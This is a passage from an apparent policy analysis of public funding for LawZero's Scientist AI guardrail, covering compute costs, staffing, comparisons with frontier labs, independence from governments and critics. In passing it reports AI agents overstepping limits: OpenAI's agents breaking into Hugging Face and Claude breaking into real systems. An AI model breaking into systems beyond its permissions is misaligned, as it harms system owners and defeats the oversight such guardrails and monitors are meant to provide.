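LawZero hasn't announced where the facility will be, how many chips it will have or when it will open. A team at Bristol began work on the British public supercomputer Isambard-AI in late 2023 with no data centre and no operations staff, and launched it less than two years later, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. At that pace, LawZero's facility would be ready by about the summer of 2028. It could be ready much sooner if 5C has room in a building it already runs.

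But LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so it will probably have to develop them at least partly on other machines. Some of that capacity will come from NVIDIA, which donated computing resources in July 2026. LawZero (2026) called access to this kind of infrastructure "essential" for training and evaluating the main parts of Scientist AI, but did not disclose how much NVIDIA had given.

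### Hiring and the Berlin office

LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026 and planned to have more than 100 within a year. By July it had about 40, and Ramadori told The Logic he could see it reaching 100 within the next year and well over 300 eventually. The date for reaching 100 had slipped by about five months. LawZero had added roughly two people a month since February and would need to add five a month to reach 100 by July 2027.

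Public money makes that more plausible, but LawZero also has to find the people. It has advertised for developers to solve "difficult training and inference problems using very large models", as well as for research scientists, a lawyer and a recruiter. Few people have trained very large models, and most of them work for companies that can pay more than a non-profit.

The Berlin office should make hiring easier because it lets LawZero recruit researchers who want to stay in Europe. As of early December 2026, nothing public suggests that the office has opened or that the Canadian machines are running. That isn't a bad sign less than three months after the announcement, but LawZero still has only plans.

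### Turning dollars into operations

Suppose LawZero spends C$200 million on computing and C$100 million on everything else. If it pays C$4 to use one chip for one hour, the computing budget would buy 50 million chip-hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips day and night for a year.

Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the top speed of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips lose much of the rest of their time waiting for data. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the total is:

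50,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

LawZero and its partners haven't disclosed a price or a type of chip, so both are assumptions. C$4 an hour is close to what specialist cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025. A facility that opens in 2027 or 2028 would presumably use newer chips, which cost more per hour but are faster. NVIDIA's B200, for example, is a little over twice as fast as the H100 at this kind of calculation. The table recalculates the total under different assumptions, using illustrative prices.

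| Scenario | Spent on compute | Price per chip-hour | Useful operations per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | C$200 million | C$4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Cheap long-term contract | C$200 million | C$2 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Shortage of chips | C$200 million | C$8 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Newer chips, such as the B200 | C$200 million | C$6 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
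| Inefficient experimental code | C$200 million | C$4 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| German money stays in Berlin | C$75 million | C$4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The last row assumes that Germany won't let LawZero spend the German money on machines in Canada, and that half of Canada's C$150 million goes on staff in Montréal. Together, these would reduce the total more than doubling chip prices would, so the German conditions could matter more than anything LawZero negotiates with Hypertec.

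It seems optimistic to assume that LawZero will get the cheap contract. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a Second Thoughts blog post, describes companies racing to develop and sell AI, and as its title suggests, this has made compute scarce. LawZero's code is also quite likely to be inefficient, at least at first, because its methods are new and engineers have had years to speed up the standard ones. A reasonable range is therefore about 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

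This is a lot of compute for one organisation by Canadian standards. Canada's investments in sovereign compute total C$1 billion, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The federal fund that helps companies pay for compute gives each company at most C$5 million, according to Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*.

### Starting from scratch or from an open model

LawZero could use the compute to train a model from scratch or to adapt an open model, which anyone can download. Training from scratch costs far more.

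Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost C$33 million under the starting assumptions. C$200 million would pay for six such runs if LawZero spent none of it on the experiments it would need beforehand.

Suppose LawZero takes an open model with 32 billion parameters, about the size of the larger models it has already tested, and trains it on another 100 billion tokens. That would take about 2 × 10²² operations and cost C$53,000. LawZero could try a hundred versions for about C$5 million, less than 2% of the C$300 million. Bengio and colleagues suggested this kind of cheap experiment in their theory paper.

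The Logic reported in July that LawZero plans to start with existing models and won't build its own language model from scratch in the short term. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, said that "maybe at the end" it would have a totally new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. That is more tentative than the 2025 plan, in which LawZero would work on the quick and complete versions at the same time.

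Contextualization could add a lot to the cost of a new model, because LawZero has to rewrite the training data first. It would probably use a language model for most of the rewriting. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations to read 20 trillion tokens and write 20 trillion new ones. That would cost C$7 million if the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training. Chips are usually much less efficient at generating text, and at a quarter of that efficiency the cost would be C$28 million, nearly as much as the training run. LawZero could save money by rewriting only the most useful part of the data.

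Before it spends most of the money, LawZero can test whether contextualized data makes an open model more honest, at a cost of well under C$10 million. A good result wouldn't be conclusive, because an adapted model keeps some of the habits it learned by imitating people, but it would give LawZero a much better reason to pay for a full training run.

### How this compares with the frontier companies

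*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how Anthropic's models have improved. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026 in response to an OpenAI proposal to limit how fast AI advances. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

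The starting estimate for LawZero is about 70% of that figure. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said some Claude models needed far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. These figures alone don't show that a non-profit in Montréal could afford to train something like Claude.

It almost certainly couldn't. The comparison counts everything LawZero might spend on compute over several years, but only the final training run for one company's model. The company also paid for many experiments before that run, including failed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has compiled what three developers spent. The table converts its figures at C$1.40 to the US dollar.

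| Developer | Period | Research compute | Running models for users | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | C$5.7 billion | C$3.8 billion | C$4.1 billion |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | C$199 million | C$53 million | C$67 million |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | C$256 million | C$13 million | C$101 million |
| LawZero (estimate) | Four years | C$200 million | None yet | C$100 million |

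At C$4 per chip-hour, Anthropic's research compute for 2025 comes to about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 20 runs of 10²⁶. Anthropic probably pays less per hour than LawZero would, so the real number is probably higher. LawZero's C$200 million would have kept Anthropic's research going for less than two weeks. Most of the money behind a cutting-edge model is spent on things other than the final run, which is why Second Thoughts can describe such a model as a "multi-billion-dollar proposition" that only five companies have been able to afford, even though a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about C$280 million at the same price.

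MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are closer to LawZero's size. MiniMax spent about C$200 million on research compute in nine months. If LawZero spread the same amount over four years, its annual compute spending would be about a fifth of MiniMax's. LawZero could operate at the scale of a serious smaller developer for less than a year or run a modest research laboratory for several years.

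LawZero would also get less out of each operation. McCandlish said that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms, and he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. The companies keep most of these methods secret. If LawZero needed three times as many operations as Anthropic to train an equally good model, its 7 × 10²⁵ operations would achieve only as much as about 2.4 × 10²⁵ of Anthropic's.

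Consequence invariance widens the gap because it rules out standard reinforcement learning. Kaplan explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code during this stage of training. LawZero would have to find another way to teach those skills, even with a training run as large as Claude's.

LawZero has no users, so spending on them matters less for now. But revenue from users funds the companies' next models, and the companies learn from users' conversations where their current models go wrong. If many businesses adopted LawZero's guardrail, somebody would have to pay to run it on every step their AI agents took.

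LawZero's compute budget would also not be large compared with what the companies already spend on safety. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That work includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation. The same share of Anthropic's 2025 spending would be about C$340 million for the year, more than Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total. One week may not be typical, but Anthropic's total spending has probably risen since 2025, so the real figure could easily be higher.

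McCandlish's point about algorithms gives LawZero some hope. If good ideas matter more than the amount of compute, a small organisation with a better idea has a chance, and Bengio thinks he has such an idea. LawZero can also start, for free, from open models that other developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars building. With this budget, it can run large experiments and perhaps build a good specialised guardrail. It can't expect to match the frontier companies at training general models, and it would struggle to build a guardrail that had to be as capable as their best agents at everything.

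### How long the money would last

LawZero doesn't publish its salaries, but FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit, offers US$100,000 to US$175,000 a year in its job advert *Infrastructure Engineer*. The middle of that range is about C$190,000. Adding 30% for benefits, offices and travel brings the cost to roughly C$250,000 per person, or C$25 million a year for a staff of 100. Administrators would probably cost less and star researchers much more.

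LawZero could spread the C$300 million out or try to grow as quickly as possible:

| | Steady spending | Fast spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 200 |
| Staff costs per year | C$25 million | C$50 million |
| Compute per year | C$50 million | C$100 million |
| Chips in constant use at C$4 an hour | About 1,400 | About 2,900 |
| Total per year | C$75 million | C$150 million |
| How long C$300 million lasts | Four years | Two years |

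Either way, LawZero spends C$200 million on compute and gets about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Steady spending would give the researchers longer to think and let them do the big training runs later, when chips should be faster. Fast spending might produce a guardrail early enough to keep up with the agents it is meant to check. Agents are improving so quickly that four years looks like a very long time. But LawZero has yet to show that its method works even on a small scale, and more staff may not help it do so much sooner.

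Compute is two-thirds of the total in both cases, short of the "vast majority" that LawZero had in mind. If LawZero kept its staff to 100 and spent C$100 million a year on compute, that share would rise to 80% and the money would last about two years and five months.

The first year would cost less than the table suggests, because LawZero can't hire 60 people at once, and 40 staff cost only about C$10 million a year. It will also have some donations left, but donors had given only about US$35 million (C$50 million) by August 2025. After two years of fast spending, LawZero would need three times that amount every year just to keep its staff and chips.

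## Is this a sound use of public money?

C$300 million is small next to what the leading AI companies spend, but very large for public research into AI safety. Governments have good reasons to pay for research like LawZero's. It is harder to justify promising so much to a single organisation before anyone has tested its main idea.

### Why taxpayers?

A public good is something everyone can benefit from, whether or not they helped pay for it. A published method for controlling AI agents would be one, so each company has a reason to wait for somebody else to develop it. Competition adds to the problem. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, the philanthropist Cari Tuna described "immense competitive pressure" to advance AI quickly.

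Companies do pay for safety research, though, and Anthropic alone probably spends more on it each year than Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total. But a company mostly tries to make its own kind of model safer, so it has little reason to develop a design that gives up standard reinforcement learning, one of its best tools. OpenAI more or less conceded this in February 2026, when it gave US$7.5 million to outside researchers and said they could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The public-good argument is therefore stronger for unusual designs such as Scientist AI than for safety research in general.

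Private donors could pay instead, and they may soon have much more to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about US$40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about C$560 million a year, nearly twice the whole LawZero commitment. On the morning of the LawZero announcement, the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to EQS-Media's *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026).

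So LawZero might have managed without governments. But Berger's forecast depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers need to scrutinise. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood runs on a US$36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The couple behind that funder, Tuna and Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated US$500 million. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that their investments have influenced Redwood's work. But if a serious accident caused AI shares to crash, there could be less money for investigating accidents when it was most needed, whereas tax revenue depends much less on those share prices.

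Universities could also test unusual designs, but they rarely have enough chips. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, offered its grantees up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2025). Divided among the 60 projects it chose, that is about C$152,000 each, enough to run four chips for a year at C$4 per chip per hour. That is too little to train a large new model, but it would pay for almost three runs adapting an open model with 32 billion parameters, which is how LawZero could first test its method. The need for compute is a good reason to fund the later stages of LawZero's plan, but it doesn't explain why the governments had to promise that money before seeing results from the early stages.

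Supporters can also argue, with only partial truth in LawZero's case, that a non-profit has no product to rush out. LawZero plans to demonstrate working products in 2027 and wants companies to buy its guardrail. A minister who wants something to show before an election can also create much the same pressure to rush as an investor who wants it before a share sale.

### One organisation or many?

Canada and Germany are funding one organisation and one design with a sum that could support a whole field. The table compares it with other recent commitments, converting pounds at C$1.82 and US dollars at C$1.40.

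| Recipient | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | One organisation developing one main design |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million in the June 2026 strategy | Model evaluations and research by many groups |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (C$49 million) | 60 research projects |
| AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300 million | Computing for small and medium-sized companies |
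| Resolution | US$160 million (C$224 million) | One new non-profit, with private money |
| Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Shares in one company |

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the closest comparison within Canada. Ottawa set it up in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, and it supports research through CIFAR and the National Research Council. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised to expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". It received C$50 million in the June strategy (BetaKit, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*), a third of Canada's share for LawZero.

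The gap may be smaller than that. Ottawa had planned to spend C$50 million on the institute before it opened, according to Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector*, and in December 2026 Solomon added C$2 million for research on cyber defence. If the June money was entirely new, the institute has been promised C$102 million, about two-thirds of Canada's share for LawZero. Canada would still be spending more on one possible solution than on the public body that could tell it whether that or any other solution works.

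The Alignment Project funds many projects, chosen by competition, instead of backing one organisation as LawZero's funders do. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The winners work in fields as different as economics and cognitive science, and their grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Canada contributed C$1 million to the fund (Government of Canada, 2025) and has promised LawZero 150 times as much.

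LawZero was one of the 60 winners, with a project on contextualization and on having one component check another's hypotheses. Scientist AI has therefore succeeded in at least one large competition, which counts in its favour. But Bengio sat on the fund's advisory board, which makes the result somewhat less independent, and a grant of at most £1 million shows only that reviewers thought the idea was worth trying. Neither government has described a similar competition for the C$300 million, which is at least 160 times as large as that grant.

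At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, C$300 million would pay for about 365 grants, but the fund's staff thought only 101 proposals were good enough to shortlist. A government that tried to spend the whole sum this way in one round would end up funding proposals that the experts had turned down. Small grants also can't pay for a large system.

As a middle course, the governments could fund several organisations of moderate size. Suppose ten teams each received C$30 million for a different design, and each had an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. To match that, LawZero would have to be eight times as likely to succeed with C$300 million as each team would be with C$30 million. That seems implausible for the early research, which mainly tests whether the idea works. It is more plausible for building a complete system, since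 C$30 million wouldn't cover a single C$33 million training run.

At least one experienced private funder has also given a large sum to a single organisation. Resolution, a new organisation that combines automated safety research with theory, raised US$160 million from Coefficient Giving within a couple of months and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is about C$7.5 million per employee, about the same as C$300 million for LawZero, which had about 40 employees in July. But Coefficient Giving supports several competing approaches, including LawZero's, so it can tolerate some of them failing.

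It would make sense for the governments to fund LawZero's early experiments now, and pay for the big training runs only if the experiments go well. They could also fund some of LawZero's rivals. Now would be a good time, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, although the institute had earlier said applications for a second round would open that summer. Canada could pay for another round the size of the first with a third of its LawZero share.

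The governments could also hedge their spending on hardware. Canada's 2026 budget includes plans to give Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). If an AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 1,400 chips that LawZero might run under the steady spending plan would use about 2 megawatts, or 0.4% of that capacity. Ottawa could reserve a small share for safety researchers and let LawZero use most of that share at first. If Scientist AI failed, other researchers could take over the machines. LawZero would probably have to wait longer for its chips, though, because the government hasn't yet worked out how the wider plan will operate.

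### Independence from two governments

LawZero wanted to be insulated from governments, but Canada and Germany have now promised it up to six times what it had raised by August 2025. If they pay in full, they will have provided about 86% of the funding it has disclosed.

The board offers some protection. Its directors can refuse to change the research programme, turn down a grant with unacceptable conditions, or resign publicly. Several are well known enough for a resignation to embarrass a minister. But the directors can't make a government pay the next instalment, and once LawZero has hired 200 people and signed a long contract for chips, it will find it much harder to turn money down.

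Having two funders helps if only one loses interest. Both countries are due to hold federal elections by 2029, so a four-year programme that began in 2027 would outlast both governments' current terms. If LawZero were spending C$75 million a year, C$25 million of it on staff, and one country stopped paying its half, LawZero could keep all its staff but would have to cut its spending on compute from C$50 million to C$12.5 million. It could continue as a research group but couldn't build much. And if each country's money has to stay in that country, LawZero couldn't easily use Canadian money to keep the Berlin office open.

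Having two government funders does not protect LawZero's independence when both want the same thing. Cohere is the obvious example. Both Canada and Germany support the company, and Canada has agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in its shares, more than ten times the Canadian commitment to LawZero. If LawZero found that Cohere's agents were unsafe, publishing the result could reduce the value of Canada's investment. The Canadian government might also want Cohere to have LawZero's methods before foreign competitors do. There is no sign that either problem has arisen, but LawZero would be more credible if it agreed with both governments in advance that it could publish such findings without their approval.

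Outsiders can check this only if they can read the agreements. The Cohere investment isn't an encouraging precedent, since Solomon explained in BetaKit's *Q&A* why taxpayers shouldn't expect to learn more about its terms. But a non-profit that wants to produce a global public good has far fewer commercial reasons for secrecy than companies often do.

LawZero's other possible funders would all have conflicts of interest too. AI companies would have a stake in its findings, and many of the largest donors made or expect to make their money from AI. A mixture of public and private funding would be safer than either alone, as long as no single source paid for most of the work.

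### Could it speed up the AI it is supposed to check?

In its September release, LawZero said it expected Scientist AI to provide guardrails and "accelerate scientific breakthroughs". AI research is a science, so Scientist AI could also help companies build more powerful agents if it predicts well enough.

Suppose one in 20 ideas for improving a model works. A company that tests ideas at random would need 20 experiments, on average, to find a good one. If Scientist AI could rule out three-quarters of the bad ideas without losing any good ones, the company would need fewer than six. It could then find more than three times as many improvements with the same compute, and some of them might make agents harder to control.

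LawZero could refuse such requests on its own servers, but it would have less control over how others use its published methods. A company could use contextualization to make an ordinary agent more capable and leave out consequence invariance, which is meant to keep a model from acquiring goals.

LawZero can fairly reply that it is unlikely to change the pace of AI much, because the leading companies have far more researchers and chips and already use their own models for research. A model that was better at recognising false claims would also be safer in some ways. But a small organisation with a good idea might matter despite its budget, and if LawZero's ideas are good enough to produce a guardrail for frontier agents, they are probably good enough to help build those agents too.

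A successful guardrail could also lead companies to take more risks. A hospital that wouldn't give an AI agent access to its patient records today might do so if LawZero's system were monitoring it. Ministers who want more businesses to use AI would welcome that. It would be a benefit if the guardrail is as good as the hospital thinks, but dangerous if it is worse.

This is a reason to decide early which results LawZero will publish, but not a good reason to refuse the money. LawZero's mission favours publishing everything, but it will sometimes have reason to withhold results that could be misused.

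### Who would use the guardrail?

Even an excellent guardrail protects people only from agents whose operators install it. In early December 2026, Canada was dealing with an apparent attack on a federal export-control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) linked the attack to AI. LawZero's guardrail wouldn't have stopped an attacker using AI, because attackers choose their own software.

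Thomas Jarzombek of the German digital ministry told rbb the day after the announcement that there was no single, simple solution to the dangers of AI. If an American superintelligence took over the whole internet, he said, no European law could stop it. He then presented LawZero as a concrete German contribution to countering the threat.

He is probably right about European law, but his reasoning also applies to LawZero. A guardrail developed in Montréal and Berlin wouldn't stop an American superintelligence unless its developer chose to use it or the United States required it. Jarzombek added that Wildberger was pushing for international monitoring and regulation, so the ministry doesn't seem to see the research as a substitute for rules. Later that month, Wildberger publicly demanded more safety from AI companies, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

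On a Friday in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, and by that evening the company had taken them offline for everyone, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). The US government could probably also make the leading developers use a guardrail, but Canada and Germany, which are paying for LawZero's, have no comparable power over those developers.

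Canada isn't planning to regulate AI heavily, even at home. Solomon has said he wants "light, tight, [and] right" regulation, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, and the 2026 budget contains no replacement for the AI bill that lapsed in Parliament. A separate bill, C-34, would make AI chatbot services assess and reduce the risks of harmful content, according to Gowling WLG, but harmful content is a different problem from an agent deleting files or breaking into a computer.

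Ottawa has more influence as a customer. It is already introducing Cohere's AI across the public service, and it could require an independent guardrail on any agent that a federal department uses. According to Mondaq, the government's emphasis on safety may affect its purchasing standards. OpenAI told the ALL IN conference that Canada was a priority market, so it might accept such a condition to win government work. The requirement would also give LawZero a realistic place to start, because the agents would be doing known tasks for an owner who wants them checked.

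An international body could spread the idea further. Canada wants to explore a Technology Stability Board that would develop shared safety standards and assess advanced models, and OpenAI has endorsed the proposal. But on 3 December Solomon wouldn't say whether anyone had agreed to create it. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, so a similar board for AI could recommend guardrails but not impose them.

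Companies might also adopt a guardrail for their own benefit, if it prevented expensive accidents or persuaded cautious customers to buy. LawZero would have to show that its guardrail catches more than the companies' own monitors do, without too many false alarms or too much extra compute.

### What the critics say

At ALL IN, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused some companies of using extinction warnings against their competitors. He also "challenged doomsday predictions", according to Kervin (2026) in *AI companies need to show their work*. He wanted proof of safety before release, and he wanted regulators to define measurable risks and developers to report incidents publicly. Governments would lead the process, with many groups taking part.

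The day before, he had told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks were real (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He objected to a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the US government relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety.

Gomez explained why this worries him in Cohere's 13 September essay, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* In 1975 the US financial regulator gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing how others could qualify. The firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez fears that a few AI companies will gain a similar hold over safety standards.

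This is a good argument against letting developers check themselves, but not against LawZero. If anything, it favours public funding, because LawZero wouldn't depend on fees from the companies whose agents it checked. Canada and Germany would still repeat part of the mistake if they made LawZero's guardrail the only one they approved.

Gomez's proposals would also help a guardrail succeed. A company that had to prove its agent was safe would have a reason to buy a guardrail, and public incident reports would show how often the guardrail failed. His insistence on measurable risks suits accidents that happen often enough to count. It is less suited to Bengio's main fear, that humanity will lose control of AI, because nobody can measure how often that happens.

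Gomez has his own interests, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and will receive far more Canadian public money than LawZero. His co-founder Nick Frosst goes further, and told Observer he doubts that AGI is coming at all. If Frosst is right, the disasters that worry Bengio most are less likely and the C$300 million buys less protection. But agents can do harm without matching people at everything. Claude broke into real systems in 2026, and a guardrail that prevented such break-ins would be useful even if AGI never arrives.

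Apart from Gomez's general complaint, the LawZero funding appears to have drawn almost no public criticism from opposition parties, researchers or taxpayers' groups in Canada or Germany. The closest came in June, when Avi Lewis, leader of Canada's left-wing New Democratic Party, called the national AI strategy "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails", according to The Tyee's *What Will Canada’s AI Strategy Mean for Jobs and Safety?* (2026). He was mainly concerned about workers and the benefits going to a few technology companies. Somebody who wants stronger guardrails might well support LawZero, but Lewis was asking for protection by government, which a research grant doesn't provide.

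Critics had a second chance to object when the budget of 5 November again mentioned Canada's C$150 million and Germany's €100 million, but they stayed silent. They may have focused on larger spending, since Canada launched its AI strategy with C$2.7 billion and its contribution to LawZero equals less than 6% of that. Their silence is weak evidence that the money is well spent, because the governments have published so few terms that critics have little to examine.
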